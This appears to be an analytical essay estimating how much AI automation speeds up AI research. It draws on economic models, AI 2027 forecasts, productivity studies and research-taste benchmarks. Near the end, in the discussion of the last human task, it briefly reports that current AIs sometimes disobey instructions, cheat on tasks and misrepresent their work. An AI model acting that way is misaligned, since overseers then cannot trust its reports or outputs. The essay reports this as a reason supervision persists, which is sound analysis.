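Making up for slow tasks with gains on other tasks matters most before full automation, while a lab still has slow tasks. After full automation, the AIs' better choices are a reason to expect a larger speedup than their working speed alone would give.

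### Weak links in economists' models of research

Economists have studied the same problem for research in general. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models a laboratory that can divide a fixed budget freely among many research tasks. People can do all the tasks and machines can do some of them, and the laboratory uses a machine wherever it gets more done per dollar. How much AI speeds up progress depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive the machines are at those tasks, and a parameter $\theta$ for the strength of bottlenecks, which plays the same role as $\rho$ above.

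In his main examples, Jones sets $\theta$ at $-1$ and starts with machines that do half the tasks and receive a third of the spending. He bases the one-third share on American and international statistics, in which wages make up about two-thirds of research spending.

| Change in the machines | Progress from the same budget |
|---|---|
| Infinitely productive at everything they already do | 2.25x |
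| Infinitely productive at half of what they already do | 1.44x |
| Take over every human task, with no gain in average productivity | 2.25x |
| Infinitely productive, and take over a quarter of the human tasks | 4x |
| Infinitely productive, and take over 90% of the human tasks | 225x |

Machines speed up research far more by taking on new tasks than by getting better at the ones they already do. For a tenfold speedup, they must take over more than about half of the human tasks, because at half they would have to be infinitely productive. If they take over 60%, they need to be 100 times as productive as today's machines, and if they take over 80%, only ten times. Jones concludes that even millions of cheap AI geniuses might not transform a field if people still had to do most of its research tasks.

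This supports Newman on partly automated research and Greenblatt on fully automated research. With no human tasks left, the ceiling in Jones's formula disappears, and doubling the productivity of the machines doubles the pace of progress. But machines that take over every task without becoming more productive give a speedup of only 2.25 (third row of the table). If they had been only just worth buying before, full automation would give no speedup. Greenblatt's conclusion therefore requires AIs that can do every task and are much faster or cheaper than people.

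Jones counts microscopes and particle accelerators as machines too, so his ceiling disappears only if they improve along with the AI. He therefore expects superintelligence to help fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, much more than drug development or particle physics. AI research resembles both groups, since its product is software but its ideas need expensive tests.

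Jones cites an earlier study of his with Mohammad Ahmadpoor as evidence that research has bottlenecks as strong as $\theta=-1$. The study estimated $\theta$ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and found that it was negative in all of them and about $-1$ in the median field. But the study is only indirect evidence about AI, because it looked at how teams' results varied with the people in them, not at what happens when one task becomes vastly faster than the others.

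He also appeals to experience. Inverting one large matrix for a statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. This is weak evidence about how strong the bottlenecks are, because even with mild bottlenecks, a huge speedup on a small task would have only a modest effect overall. Going from a lifetime to a minute makes the calculation about 40 million times faster. If such calculations had made up 5% of economists' work, even the Cobb–Douglas formula, which assumes much milder bottlenecks, would have made their work as a whole only 2.4 times faster.

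In particle physics, computers transformed some of the main tasks, but people still do a large share of the important ones. Jones credits this observation to the economist Bronwyn Hall, who also noted that new tools can create new tasks for people. This could happen in AI research too, but it would undermine Greenblatt's argument only if a superhuman AI researcher couldn't do the new tasks, in which case the AI would no longer meet the definition of superhuman.

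Jones identifies Amdahl's law with $\theta=-1$, because the law combines the speeds of the parts as a harmonic average. That matches the entry of 2.0 in the earlier table for a lab with $\rho=-1$ and nobody reassigned. But Jones's model lets the lab reallocate its spending, so at $\theta=-1$ it produces larger speedups than Amdahl's law would. In his model, a lab whose machines are infinitely productive at all but 5% of the work, measured by spending, could go 400 times as fast, compared with 20 times under Amdahl's law.

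### When quality multiplies

These formulas measure how much of each task gets done. Newman's worry about AIs that choose experiments badly is about quality, which an O-ring model fits better. The economist Michael Kremer proposed this kind of model in 1993 and named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It multiplies the qualities of the tasks together. If ten tasks each have a 90% chance of going right, the project has a 35% chance. If one of them is certain to fail, so is the project, however well and quickly everyone does the other nine. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most but not all of the steps of a recipe.

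*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds a worker with a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, an effect the paper calls focus. For example, a researcher might split her time equally between coding and interpreting results, with the quality of each equal to the fraction of her time she gives it. Her output is the product of the two qualities, $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. If an AI takes over the coding, she can spend all her time on interpretation, and output rises to $0.4\times1=0.4$ even if the AI codes at a quality of only 0.4, which is worse than her 0.5.

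Suppose the AI can also interpret results at a quality of 0.4. If it had taken over interpretation instead of coding, output would also have risen to 0.4. But once it does the coding, giving it the interpretation as well would cut output to $0.4\times0.4=0.16$. Gans and Goldfarb's first result is that automating one task changes the return to automating others, so nobody can judge the tasks one at a time. They also find that firms may need to automate several tasks together, even when the machines improve gradually, and that workers' incomes can rise under partial automation because the remaining human tasks become more valuable.

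They conclude that common measures of a job's exposure to AI, which add up the risk task by task, overstate how many workers AI will displace when the tasks depend on each other. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a May 2026 remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%. Under Amdahl's law, that would make people ten times as productive if there were enough of the remaining work for everyone to do. Gans describes a lawyer who no longer spends hours on routine documents and uses the time to understand what the client wants and to test a strategy. Some of the benefit is then better service rather than speed.

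Focus also makes the last human task harder to hand over to AI. In the two-task example, replacing the person who interprets results would be worthwhile only once the AI did it better than someone who does nothing else all day. This is a reason to expect full automation later than if the AI only had to outperform busy researchers, but not to expect a smaller speedup afterwards. If AIs do every task at least as well as the best people and 30 times as fast, the product of the task qualities is at least as high as people would achieve, and the work takes a thirtieth of the time.

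Handing work between people and machines takes extra time and effort. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps and lets AI carry out several neighbouring steps without a handover. It can then make sense to give AI a step that a person does better, because using a person would break the chain. In this model, steady improvements in AI can produce uneven gains in productivity. Suppose that AI writes the code and runs the experiment, but a person must read the result before AI writes the next piece of code. Thirty cycles a day then require the person to read 30 results. Once AI can read the results reliably, the cycles can continue overnight.

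## Estimate the speedup from superhuman coding alone

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but software progress only about 5 times as fast, because people would still choose the experiments and interpret the results. They raised the 30-fold speedup in their definition of a superhuman coder to 100-fold because the company would also have far more agents than human coders, and every agent would be as good as the best coder rather than the average one.

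By Amdahl's law, a 100-fold speedup in coding makes research five times as fast overall only if coding takes up 81% of the work, which Kokotajlo and Lifland did not claim. They asked how a company would change its research if code cost almost nothing, and identified four benefits and one drawback.

| Change in how the company works | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization: putting all the chips behind the most valuable project for a while | 1.5x to 3x |
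| Smaller experiments | 1.2x to 2x |
| Less waste of computing power | 1.2x to 2x |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1x to 1.5x |
| Lack of diversity among the AIs | 0.8x to 1x |

The largest factor, flexible prioritization, depends on how companies divide their chips among teams, so that one team's experiment can run while another team writes code. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that if the best team normally has 20% of the chips, giving it all of them would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would do little useful work while the team wrote code. Suppose the team spends seven days writing code and five days running an experiment. With five times as many chips, the experiment would take one day, and the cycle would shrink from 12 days to eight. Once coding takes no time, the extra chips would shrink the cycle from five days to one.

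The company as a whole gains less than that, because its other teams have to wait. Running five unrelated projects of equal value one after another, each on all the chips, would take as long as running them side by side, each on a fifth of the chips. Concentrating the chips helps when one project matters far more than the others, or when each result changes what the team should try next.

If code were easy to produce, teams could also look for smaller versions of their experiments, or move towards research that needs few chips, such as building the software that lets a model use tools. AIs could check every experiment for bugs beforehand and monitor it as it ran, whereas at AI companies today even medium-sized experiments commonly run overnight with nobody watching. AIs could also write more elaborate experiments that test several variables at once. However, copies of one AI share the same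 blind spots, though they could still ask people for a second opinion.

When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the five ranges in a simulation, they got 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. The lowest values multiply to 1.9 and the highest to 18. The simulated range is narrower because the simulation treats the errors in the five guesses as independent, so they partly cancel out. But the errors may not be independent, because if companies already use their chips more efficiently than Kokotajlo and Lifland think, most of the guesses are too high. The forecast does say the true uncertainty is larger than the simulated range.

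### Reasons to doubt the 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on a 5x speedup and called it "just a guess". They said it could be too low, because a superhuman coder would also help somewhat with choosing experiments and could build better training environments. It could be too high if there are bottlenecks they don't know about, or if the time people spend thinking and planning limits progress sooner than they expect.

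More worryingly, they admitted that when they extended the method to a superhuman AI researcher, it gave a multiplier of 417, which they thought was implausible and replaced with 25. That is the same as raising 417 to the power 0.53. If their estimate of 5 for the superhuman coder is too high to the same degree, it should be about 2.4. The error may lie entirely in the factors they added for the later milestone, but some evidence suggests that multiplying separate guesses tends to give high answers. When an earlier survey asked five current or former employees of AI companies about a similar scenario, their guesses for the separate factors multiplied to about 14, while their direct guesses for the overall speedup averaged about 5.

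The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a more general objection in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He argued that writing code and using chips efficiently would have to be the only bottlenecks for research to speed up as much as *AI 2027* predicts. In his experience, research depends far more on exploring the data, building intuitions and betting on hunches. Greenblatt replied in the comments that this is largely consistent with *AI 2027*, which predicts its larger multipliers only for AIs that also do the rest of the research. For superhuman coders, he would expect a multiplier of about 3 instead of 5.

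### How the forecasters revised their model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 estimates a much smaller research speedup from AI that can't yet do all the coding than the earlier timelines model did. With median settings, it predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the comparable version of the earlier model. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to the smaller speedup. Another year comes from including experiment compute, which the earlier model left out, and another from slower expected growth in computing power and staff. Updated estimates of other quantities account for the rest.

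Part of the correction is for diminishing returns. Ideas for improving software get harder to find over time, and a faster company reaches the hard ones sooner. The earlier model left this out. It assumed that if AI permanently doubled the output of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever.

Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency takes 50% more research than the one before, and that a company's research effort grows by 50% a year, so that people alone achieve one doubling a year. If AI then permanently doubles this effort, the company achieves 1.7 doublings in the first year, 1.4 in the second and 1.2 in the third, and the pace keeps falling towards one a year. The progress multiplier stays at 2 throughout, because unaided people facing the same harder problems would progress half as fast. A forecaster who treats the multiplier as a lasting doubling of today's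 pace will predict the next milestone too early.

The earlier model also overestimated the speedup from AIs that fall short of the milestone. It assumed that an AI halfway to a superhuman coder would provide half of the speedup on a logarithmic scale, which is about 2.2x if a superhuman coder provides 5x. The new model gives lower speedups for these intermediate AIs. The forecasters attribute about half of the difference to a bug and half to their choice of an optimistic curve.

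In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project moved its dates earlier again because AI agents had improved at coding faster than expected. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. These are forecasts of when AI would take over coding, not of how much that would speed up research.

A later AI Futures Project update, from summer 2026, relies most heavily on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 was doubling every five months, and that the uplift would reach about 20 when the automated coder arrived. At that rate, the amount above 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in just over four doublings, or about 21 months. The update also lowered the project's estimate of how much AI was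 speeding up software research at the start of the *AI 2027* scenario.

### Measurements on single tasks

Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

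This is an impressive result, but the 52 isn't comparable to the 100 in *AI 2027* because it measures how fast the finished code runs, not how quickly the AI writes it. The task is also unusually well suited to AI, because every attempt can be scored by timing the code and running tests. A company that has already spent years optimising its main training code would presumably gain much less.

Companies also publish the share of their code that AI writes. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Earlier in 2026, Chan and colleagues cited 50% for new code at Google. We can't convert either share into a speedup without knowing how people spend their time. Even if AI writes all of an engineer's code, she is no faster if checking it takes as long as writing it herself would have.

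The best way to measure a speedup is to assign tasks at random, letting developers use AI on some and not on others. METR did this in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. That trial used models that are now badly out of date, so it is useful mainly as a warning that self-reports can be unreliable. METR's follow-up found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks these estimates are too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in a study that might forbid it.

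The same reluctance makes new trials expensive. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tests a cheaper method on 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the paper compares these estimates with the time the staff actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. These figures cover only work that people chose to give to the agent, and they include the full time a human would have needed for a task even if nobody would have done it by hand.

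### From more code to finished software

If bottlenecks would remain after AI coding became superhuman, they should already appear on a smaller scale with ordinary AI coding. The clearest data come from outside AI research. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, with data on their use of AI. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers, before and after adoption. Across three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, the number of saved code changes rose by a cumulative 180%. Projects rose by 50%, and releases, meaning finished versions for people to use, rose by only 30%.

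The drop is even steeper if you start from lines of code. Quartz (2026) reported that conversational assistants led to 741% more lines of code, 65% more code submitted for review and 20% more releases. Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. Such speedups may be real and still have little effect on releases.

From the full pattern, the three economists estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so extra AI work is a very poor substitute for missing human work. At that elasticity, a 100-fold coding speedup in the invented lab that spends half its time on coding would speed up the lab's work overall by a factor of about 2.4 if staff can change jobs freely, and about 1.3 if they can't. But an AI lab differs from the average GitHub project, and many of its staff can both write code and do research.

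*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its engineers to double their output. The study counted pull requests, sets of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests per month before the order to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers who were active throughout had an even larger increase, to 2.3 times as many, so hiring more productive people doesn't explain the rise.

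While pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times, the cost of AI tools per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company judged its engineers by merged pull requests, so some may have split their work into smaller pull requests. If they did, the true gain is below 2.09.

### What a 4x gain at Anthropic would imply

The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, mentioned a fourfold productivity gain among staff. After debate about what the number meant, Anthropic explained that it had polled 130 employees from its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic finds the claim plausible but thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

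In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt objected that nobody outside the company could tell what kind of gain the survey had measured. The most straightforward reading is what he calls serial labour acceleration, which means the company would do equally well without AI if all its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. A 4x gain could also mean that AI is worth as much as four times the staff, which would help less than four times the speed because people get in each other's way. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

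That last reading can greatly exaggerate the benefit. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic had long put the job off because other work was more valuable, so it gained less from the fixes than it would have from four more years of an engineer's best work.

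To work out what a true 4x would do, Greenblatt uses a rough formula in which $L$ is how many times faster the staff work and $C$ is how many times more experiment compute they have:

$$\text{speed of software progress}=L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

With the same chips and $L=4$, software progress would go about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes roughly two-thirds of AI progress to software and the rest to larger training runs. AI's help with research speeds up only the software part, so AI progress as a whole would go $\tfrac{2}{3}\times2.15+\tfrac{1}{3}\approx1.75$ times as fast.

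| Estimate of how much faster AI makes staff | Software progress | All AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x: Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic in April 2026 | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 2.5x: Kwa's estimate from the amount of code | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 4x: the staff survey, read as serial labour acceleration | 2.15x | 1.75x |
| 5.3x: what doubling all AI progress would take | 2.5x | 2x |

Greenblatt isn't confident in the exponents. A 4x gain makes AI progress overall 1.3 times as fast if the exponent on labour is 0.3, and 2.1 times as fast if it is 0.7. He thought a true 4x gain was very unlikely. If he came to believe it, he would shorten his median estimate for the arrival of the automated coder from four years to about 1.3 years, mainly because it would mean that AI was already closer to that milestone than he had thought.

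Greenblatt quotes a passage from the system card in which Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed. If the observed uplift was a true 4x, staff would have to become about 40 times as fast. Greenblatt's formula gives that figure only if the exponent on labour is about 0.25, which is below the range he considers plausible. As he understands it, the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8x to double progress. He suspects that either Anthropic uses a much more conservative model than any published one, or its 4x was never meant as a precise measurement.

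### Working backwards from the amount of code

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started instead from the amount of code Anthropic's engineers merged per day, which was 8 times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI coding agents. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa asked what the increase would imply if the new code were as good as the old.

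He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that they now divide their time as well as possible. Under Cobb–Douglas, their overall output then rises by a factor of $8^{0.5}\approx2.8$. In this case, the answer hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speedup that would explain 8x the code | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in researchers' output |
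|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers should spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. They would then produce 8 times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would free nearly half their time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they should spend more of their time coding, so a modest coding speedup is enough to explain the 8x increase. The overall speedup is almost 3x in both cases.

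Kwa thinks it implausible that coding is more than 23 times as fast or that researchers spend less than 17% of their time on it, so he infers an elasticity of at least 0.5. That seems to conflict with the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues found on GitHub. The two studies measure slightly different things, since Kwa's elasticity is between code and a researcher's other work, and theirs is between AI and human effort. Padding in the code could also explain much of the difference. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though that estimate is very uncertain. If removing the padding shrinks Anthropic's 8x to 4.4x, an elasticity of 0.3 would require coding to be only about 20 times as fast, which is much more plausible than 114.

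Kwa makes several such corrections. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, and if the code is also padded, it falls to about 2. Researchers might also write code mainly because it's fun to do with AI. His central estimate is still about 2.5, though he notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree. He may overestimate how much of the extra code is useful, but he must be too pessimistic in assuming that AI gives no help with the other half of the job.

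### Signs of faster progress overall

These estimates are all consistent with what Anthropic says about its overall pace. In a system card passage that Kwa quotes, the company says AI's contribution is "well short of" a sustained doubling and that the speedup is mostly in engineering rather than research judgment. Even Kwa's figure of 2.5 would make software progress only about 1.7 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. But Anthropic hasn't published the method behind its statement, so outsiders can't check it.

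The Epoch Capabilities Index is a more public test. Epoch AI reported that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year in data up to December 2025, and by 14 points a year in data up to September 2026. AI coding improved greatly over that time, but the score's rate of increase hardly changed.

AI could have sped up progress even though the line stayed steady. If Greenblatt's 1.55 is right, AI made overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, and the index would have risen by about 13 points a year without it. That difference is too small to detect without knowing how fast the index would have risen without AI's help, and that rate may be falling as ideas get harder to find. Kokotajlo suggested in December 2025 that progress since 2024 had been unusually fast because companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, a method of training models by trial and error, and that they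 couldn't keep scaling it at that rate. Help from AI might have offset such a slowdown.

Anthropic staff began using Mythos Preview in late February 2026, and the models they develop with its help take months to appear. So the index is good evidence against a large speedup before 2026, but weaker evidence about the speedup from the latest coding agents.

### Why the gap is so large

Bottlenecks are the obvious explanation for why speedups are large on individual tasks but small overall. If they are responsible, work should pile up before the slow step, faster coding should help less and less, and speeding up the slow step should release a burst of finished work. Code review shows some signs of this. At the company that ordered a doubling of output, reviewers left more comments on each pull request after the order, and developers who adopted AI waited somewhat longer for reviews. Anthropic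 expects human review to become a bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. But Claude already reviews every proposed change there, so this bottleneck may not last.

The extra code may also be worth less. If so, a company could drop much of its extra work with little loss, and hiring more reviewers would only help it finish things that few people need. Kwa gives examples from METR, where staff now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found moderately more new apps in four large app stores but no increase in total use, which fits this explanation. Total use may also have failed to grow because people have no more time for apps, a limit with no close equivalent in AI research.

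If the cause is slow adoption, the gap should narrow even if the models stop improving, as people learn to use them and companies reorganise. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found that developers' accumulated use of AI explained more of their gains than the order to double output did. Releases also come later than the code that goes into them, so some of the missing releases may still be coming. If this explanation is right, today's figures underestimate what the same tools will eventually do.

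Finally, people may overestimate how much AI helps them. If so, the gap should shrink when researchers use records of what people did instead of surveys. Overestimation probably explains part of the difference between the 4x in Anthropic's survey and Greenblatt's 1.55. It can't explain why GitHub developers saved 180% more changes but made only 30% more releases, because neither number depends on people's opinions.

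These explanations lead to different forecasts for a superhuman coder. Slow adoption would matter little, because the AIs could code without waiting for people to learn new tools. Bottlenecks outside coding would remain, and a company with almost free code would presumably write even more code that it barely needs.

The invented lab gives a rough estimate of the speedup. Making coding 100 times as fast made its staff 3.3 to 10 times as productive, for elasticities from 0.5 to 1. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would then be 1.9 to 3.5 times as fast. An elasticity of 0.25 would lower this to about 1.6 times. To reach the fivefold speedup in *AI 2027*, superhuman coders would have to help as much as making the entire staff 19 times as fast.

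This makes a multiplier of 2 to 3.5 more believable than 5, but we can't rule out 5 from current data. Flexible prioritization, the largest factor in the original estimate, starts to work properly only when coding takes almost no time, and no company has reached that point. If the forecast is right that four years of human work would remain then, a multiplier of 2 to 3.5 would delay the superhuman AI researcher by roughly 4 to 14 months compared with a multiplier of 5.

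## Estimate how long the remaining research tasks need people

Once a superhuman AI researcher exists, by definition no research task needs a person. Until then, some tasks do, and they slow down research, including the research needed to automate them. For example, if a company has superhuman coders but people still choose its experiments, people also have to choose the experiments for building an AI that chooses experiments well.

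A hard task that still needs people therefore delays the milestone in two ways. The company still has to automate it, and until then it keeps the progress multiplier low. Both effects end at the milestone, so including both isn't double counting. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's argument still has to estimate how long it will take to reach the milestone.

### From years of human work to months

Kokotajlo and Lifland based their human-only estimate for the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher on four cases.

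| What the superhuman coder still lacks | Probability | Human-only time (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | None |
| Skills that new training environments could teach with no more computing power than the coder needed | 25% | 2 years |
| Skills that would take much more computing power to teach | 30% | About 5 years |
| Something that requires a scientific advance, such as learning from far less data | 30% | About 5 years |

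The first case gets 15% because people have often guessed wrong about which skills AI will find hard. In the third case, the company would have to wait until better algorithms made the training affordable. Combining the last three cases gives a median of 4 years, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the multiplier to rise from 5 to 25 as AI takes over more of the judgment, so the wait is shorter than it would be at a constant 5. Their simulation gave a median wait of 0.3 years, or about four months, with a 10% chance of more than 0.95 years. Four forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a longer combined median of 0.55 years, with a range that extended to 2.1 years.

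A simplified calculation shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose people alone would need $T$ years, and the multiplier grows from $m_0$ to $m_1$ by the same percentage with each equal piece of the work. The wait is then

$$T\,\frac{1/m_0-1/m_1}{\ln(m_1/m_0)}$$

| Multiplier at the start and end | If people need 1.5 years | If people need 4 years | If people need 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 25 | 2 months | 5 months | 12 months |
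| 3.5 to 25 | 2 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| 2 to 25 | 3 months | 9 months | 22 months |
| 2 to 10 | 4 months | 12 months | 30 months |

The starting multiplier matters more than the final one because the company spends most of its time working at the slower speeds. If superhuman coding at first makes software progress only 2 to 3.5 times as fast, four years of human work would take six months to a year. The estimate of how long humans alone would take matters even more, and it rests almost entirely on judgment.

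### Does judgment lag behind coding?

Newman expected AI to lag at tasks with no clear measure of success. Companies can train an AI to code by letting it make many attempts and rewarding the ones that pass tests. There is no comparable test of whether a research direction deserves a year of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for this in their fourth case, in which the two kinds of task differ so much that developers need new training methods.

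Lifland replied that long coding projects have the same problem. A project that takes months produces few intermediate results that anyone can check, so an AI that could finish such projects would already have learned to work without a clear score. The 2025 forecast gives the example of writing clean, secure code that does what the lead scientist intended. A method that taught an AI to write such code might also teach it to do research.

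This is a good reason to expect a short gap between the two milestones, but not to expect a superhuman AI researcher any sooner. If coding and research depend on the same difficult skill, the superhuman coder arrives later than it would if it needed only tests. The difficulty Newman described would then delay the first milestone instead of widening the gap.

Lifland's reply is less convincing for decisions whose results are rare and expensive to obtain. A long coding project ends with a program that people can run, and developers can train an AI on thousands of such projects. A company makes only a few large bets on research directions each year, and it seldom learns what the rejected ones would have achieved. If any skill still needs people long after coding no longer does, it will probably be making those bets.

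### Research taste as the last human task

In the AI Futures Model, getting from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher is entirely a matter of improving research taste. Lifland explained in his interview with AXRP that if taste stayed at today's level, even unlimited coding labour would make software progress only about 15 times as fast, because the company would have the same experiment compute and be no better at deciding how to use it. The model has no such early limit on the gains from better taste. An AI with five times as much taste gets five times as much value from the same experiment compute.

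The AI Futures Project lists three things that determine how long this stage lasts:

- how much automated coding speeds up research
- how good AI's taste already is when the automated coder arrives
- how quickly AI's taste improves as companies put more into training

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the best researcher at an AI company gets about four times as much value from each experiment as the median one. Under Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025, AI would match the median researcher's taste in May 2030, around the time it made coding ten times as fast. It would then have to improve by a factor of four to match the best researcher.

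In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median estimate of 1.25 years to get from the automated coder to an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI research is one of those tasks, so his median for the taste stage can't be longer than that. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that he had raised by about a tenth his estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves, after seeing early results from a new test. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast with that update, expected research to involve delays that the model leaves out, so he gave a 25% chance that the step from the automated coder to the expert-level AI would take at least six months, however short the model's estimate.

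Halstead suggested checking AI's work as another candidate for the last human task, since AI might become technically able to do the work before people can trust its reasoning and reports. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that current AIs sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. An AI that did those things would still need a supervisor, even if it had excellent taste.

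### Tests of research judgment

The new test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), measures one part of taste, which is how well an AI designs experiments and learns from them once somebody else has chosen the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 20 AI models eight research tasks, including selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. Each model only described the experiments to run. A second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code and reported the results, so a model gained nothing from being a better coder.

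Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had the same coding AI and limits but could not use AI to plan experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was the standard for that task.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much chip time to reach the same score. It also cost about a thirtieth as much. The chip-time efficiency of leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

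If the experts were typical researchers at an AI company, a model at 2.3 would still be below the best researchers, whom Kokotajlo and Lifland put at about 4. Doubling every three months, it would catch up before the end of the year. AI reached expert level here while companies still needed human coders, which is evidence against Newman's view that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will acquire late.

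There are two reasons for caution. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and clear scores, where Newman would expect AI to do well. The models' final scores relative to the experts' have also doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. Efficiency can grow faster than final scores because scores tend to rise slowly late in an attempt, so a model that ends up only slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. Efficiency may therefore overstate how much the models' research has improved.

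Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of trend. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive because it assumes the trend holds for research at AI companies and will continue.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) also let AIs choose the question. Six models read seven recent papers about language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, predicted whether each would reach a threshold it had set, and ranked them. Other AIs then tried to run every experiment, and three AI judges rated the results.

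The judges considered 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The models were worse at choosing between their ideas. Their first choice was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment the model had written down first. The models also had similar ideas. For one paper, all four larger models began with the same check of the same argument, both alone and in teams. A company with thousands of copies of such a model might get much less variety than you'd expect from the number of copies.

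Kanke didn't compare the AI with human researchers, so the study doesn't show that people would have chosen better. The experiments were also tiny, running for at most 45 minutes on one chip. The results still suggest that AI is further along at producing reasonable ideas than at picking the best ones, which is what matters when each experiment is expensive.

Judgment is harder to test when nobody can run the experiment. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from experienced AI safety researchers' preferences between research proposals. Experts often disagree, so Anthropic looked for cases where they agreed. According to Kanke, AI judges did little better than chance. A commenter on the forum post *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which may be too little to form a considered opinion.

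The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* reports a more favourable result. Claude proposed the next step in a research project, and another copy of Claude, which could see how the project turned out, compared it with the human researcher's step. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.7's step in 50% of cases and Claude Mythos's in 60%. But Claude received the context from just before the researcher took a detour. If the test used only such moments, it compared Claude with researchers who were about to make a mistake.

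### Evidence from whole research projects

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) had AI agents work on the research questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Two papers are far too few to estimate a failure rate. Still, the failures were in the part of the job that TasteVal leaves out, and Kanke cites the study to support the claim that agents judge poorly when they have enough evidence.

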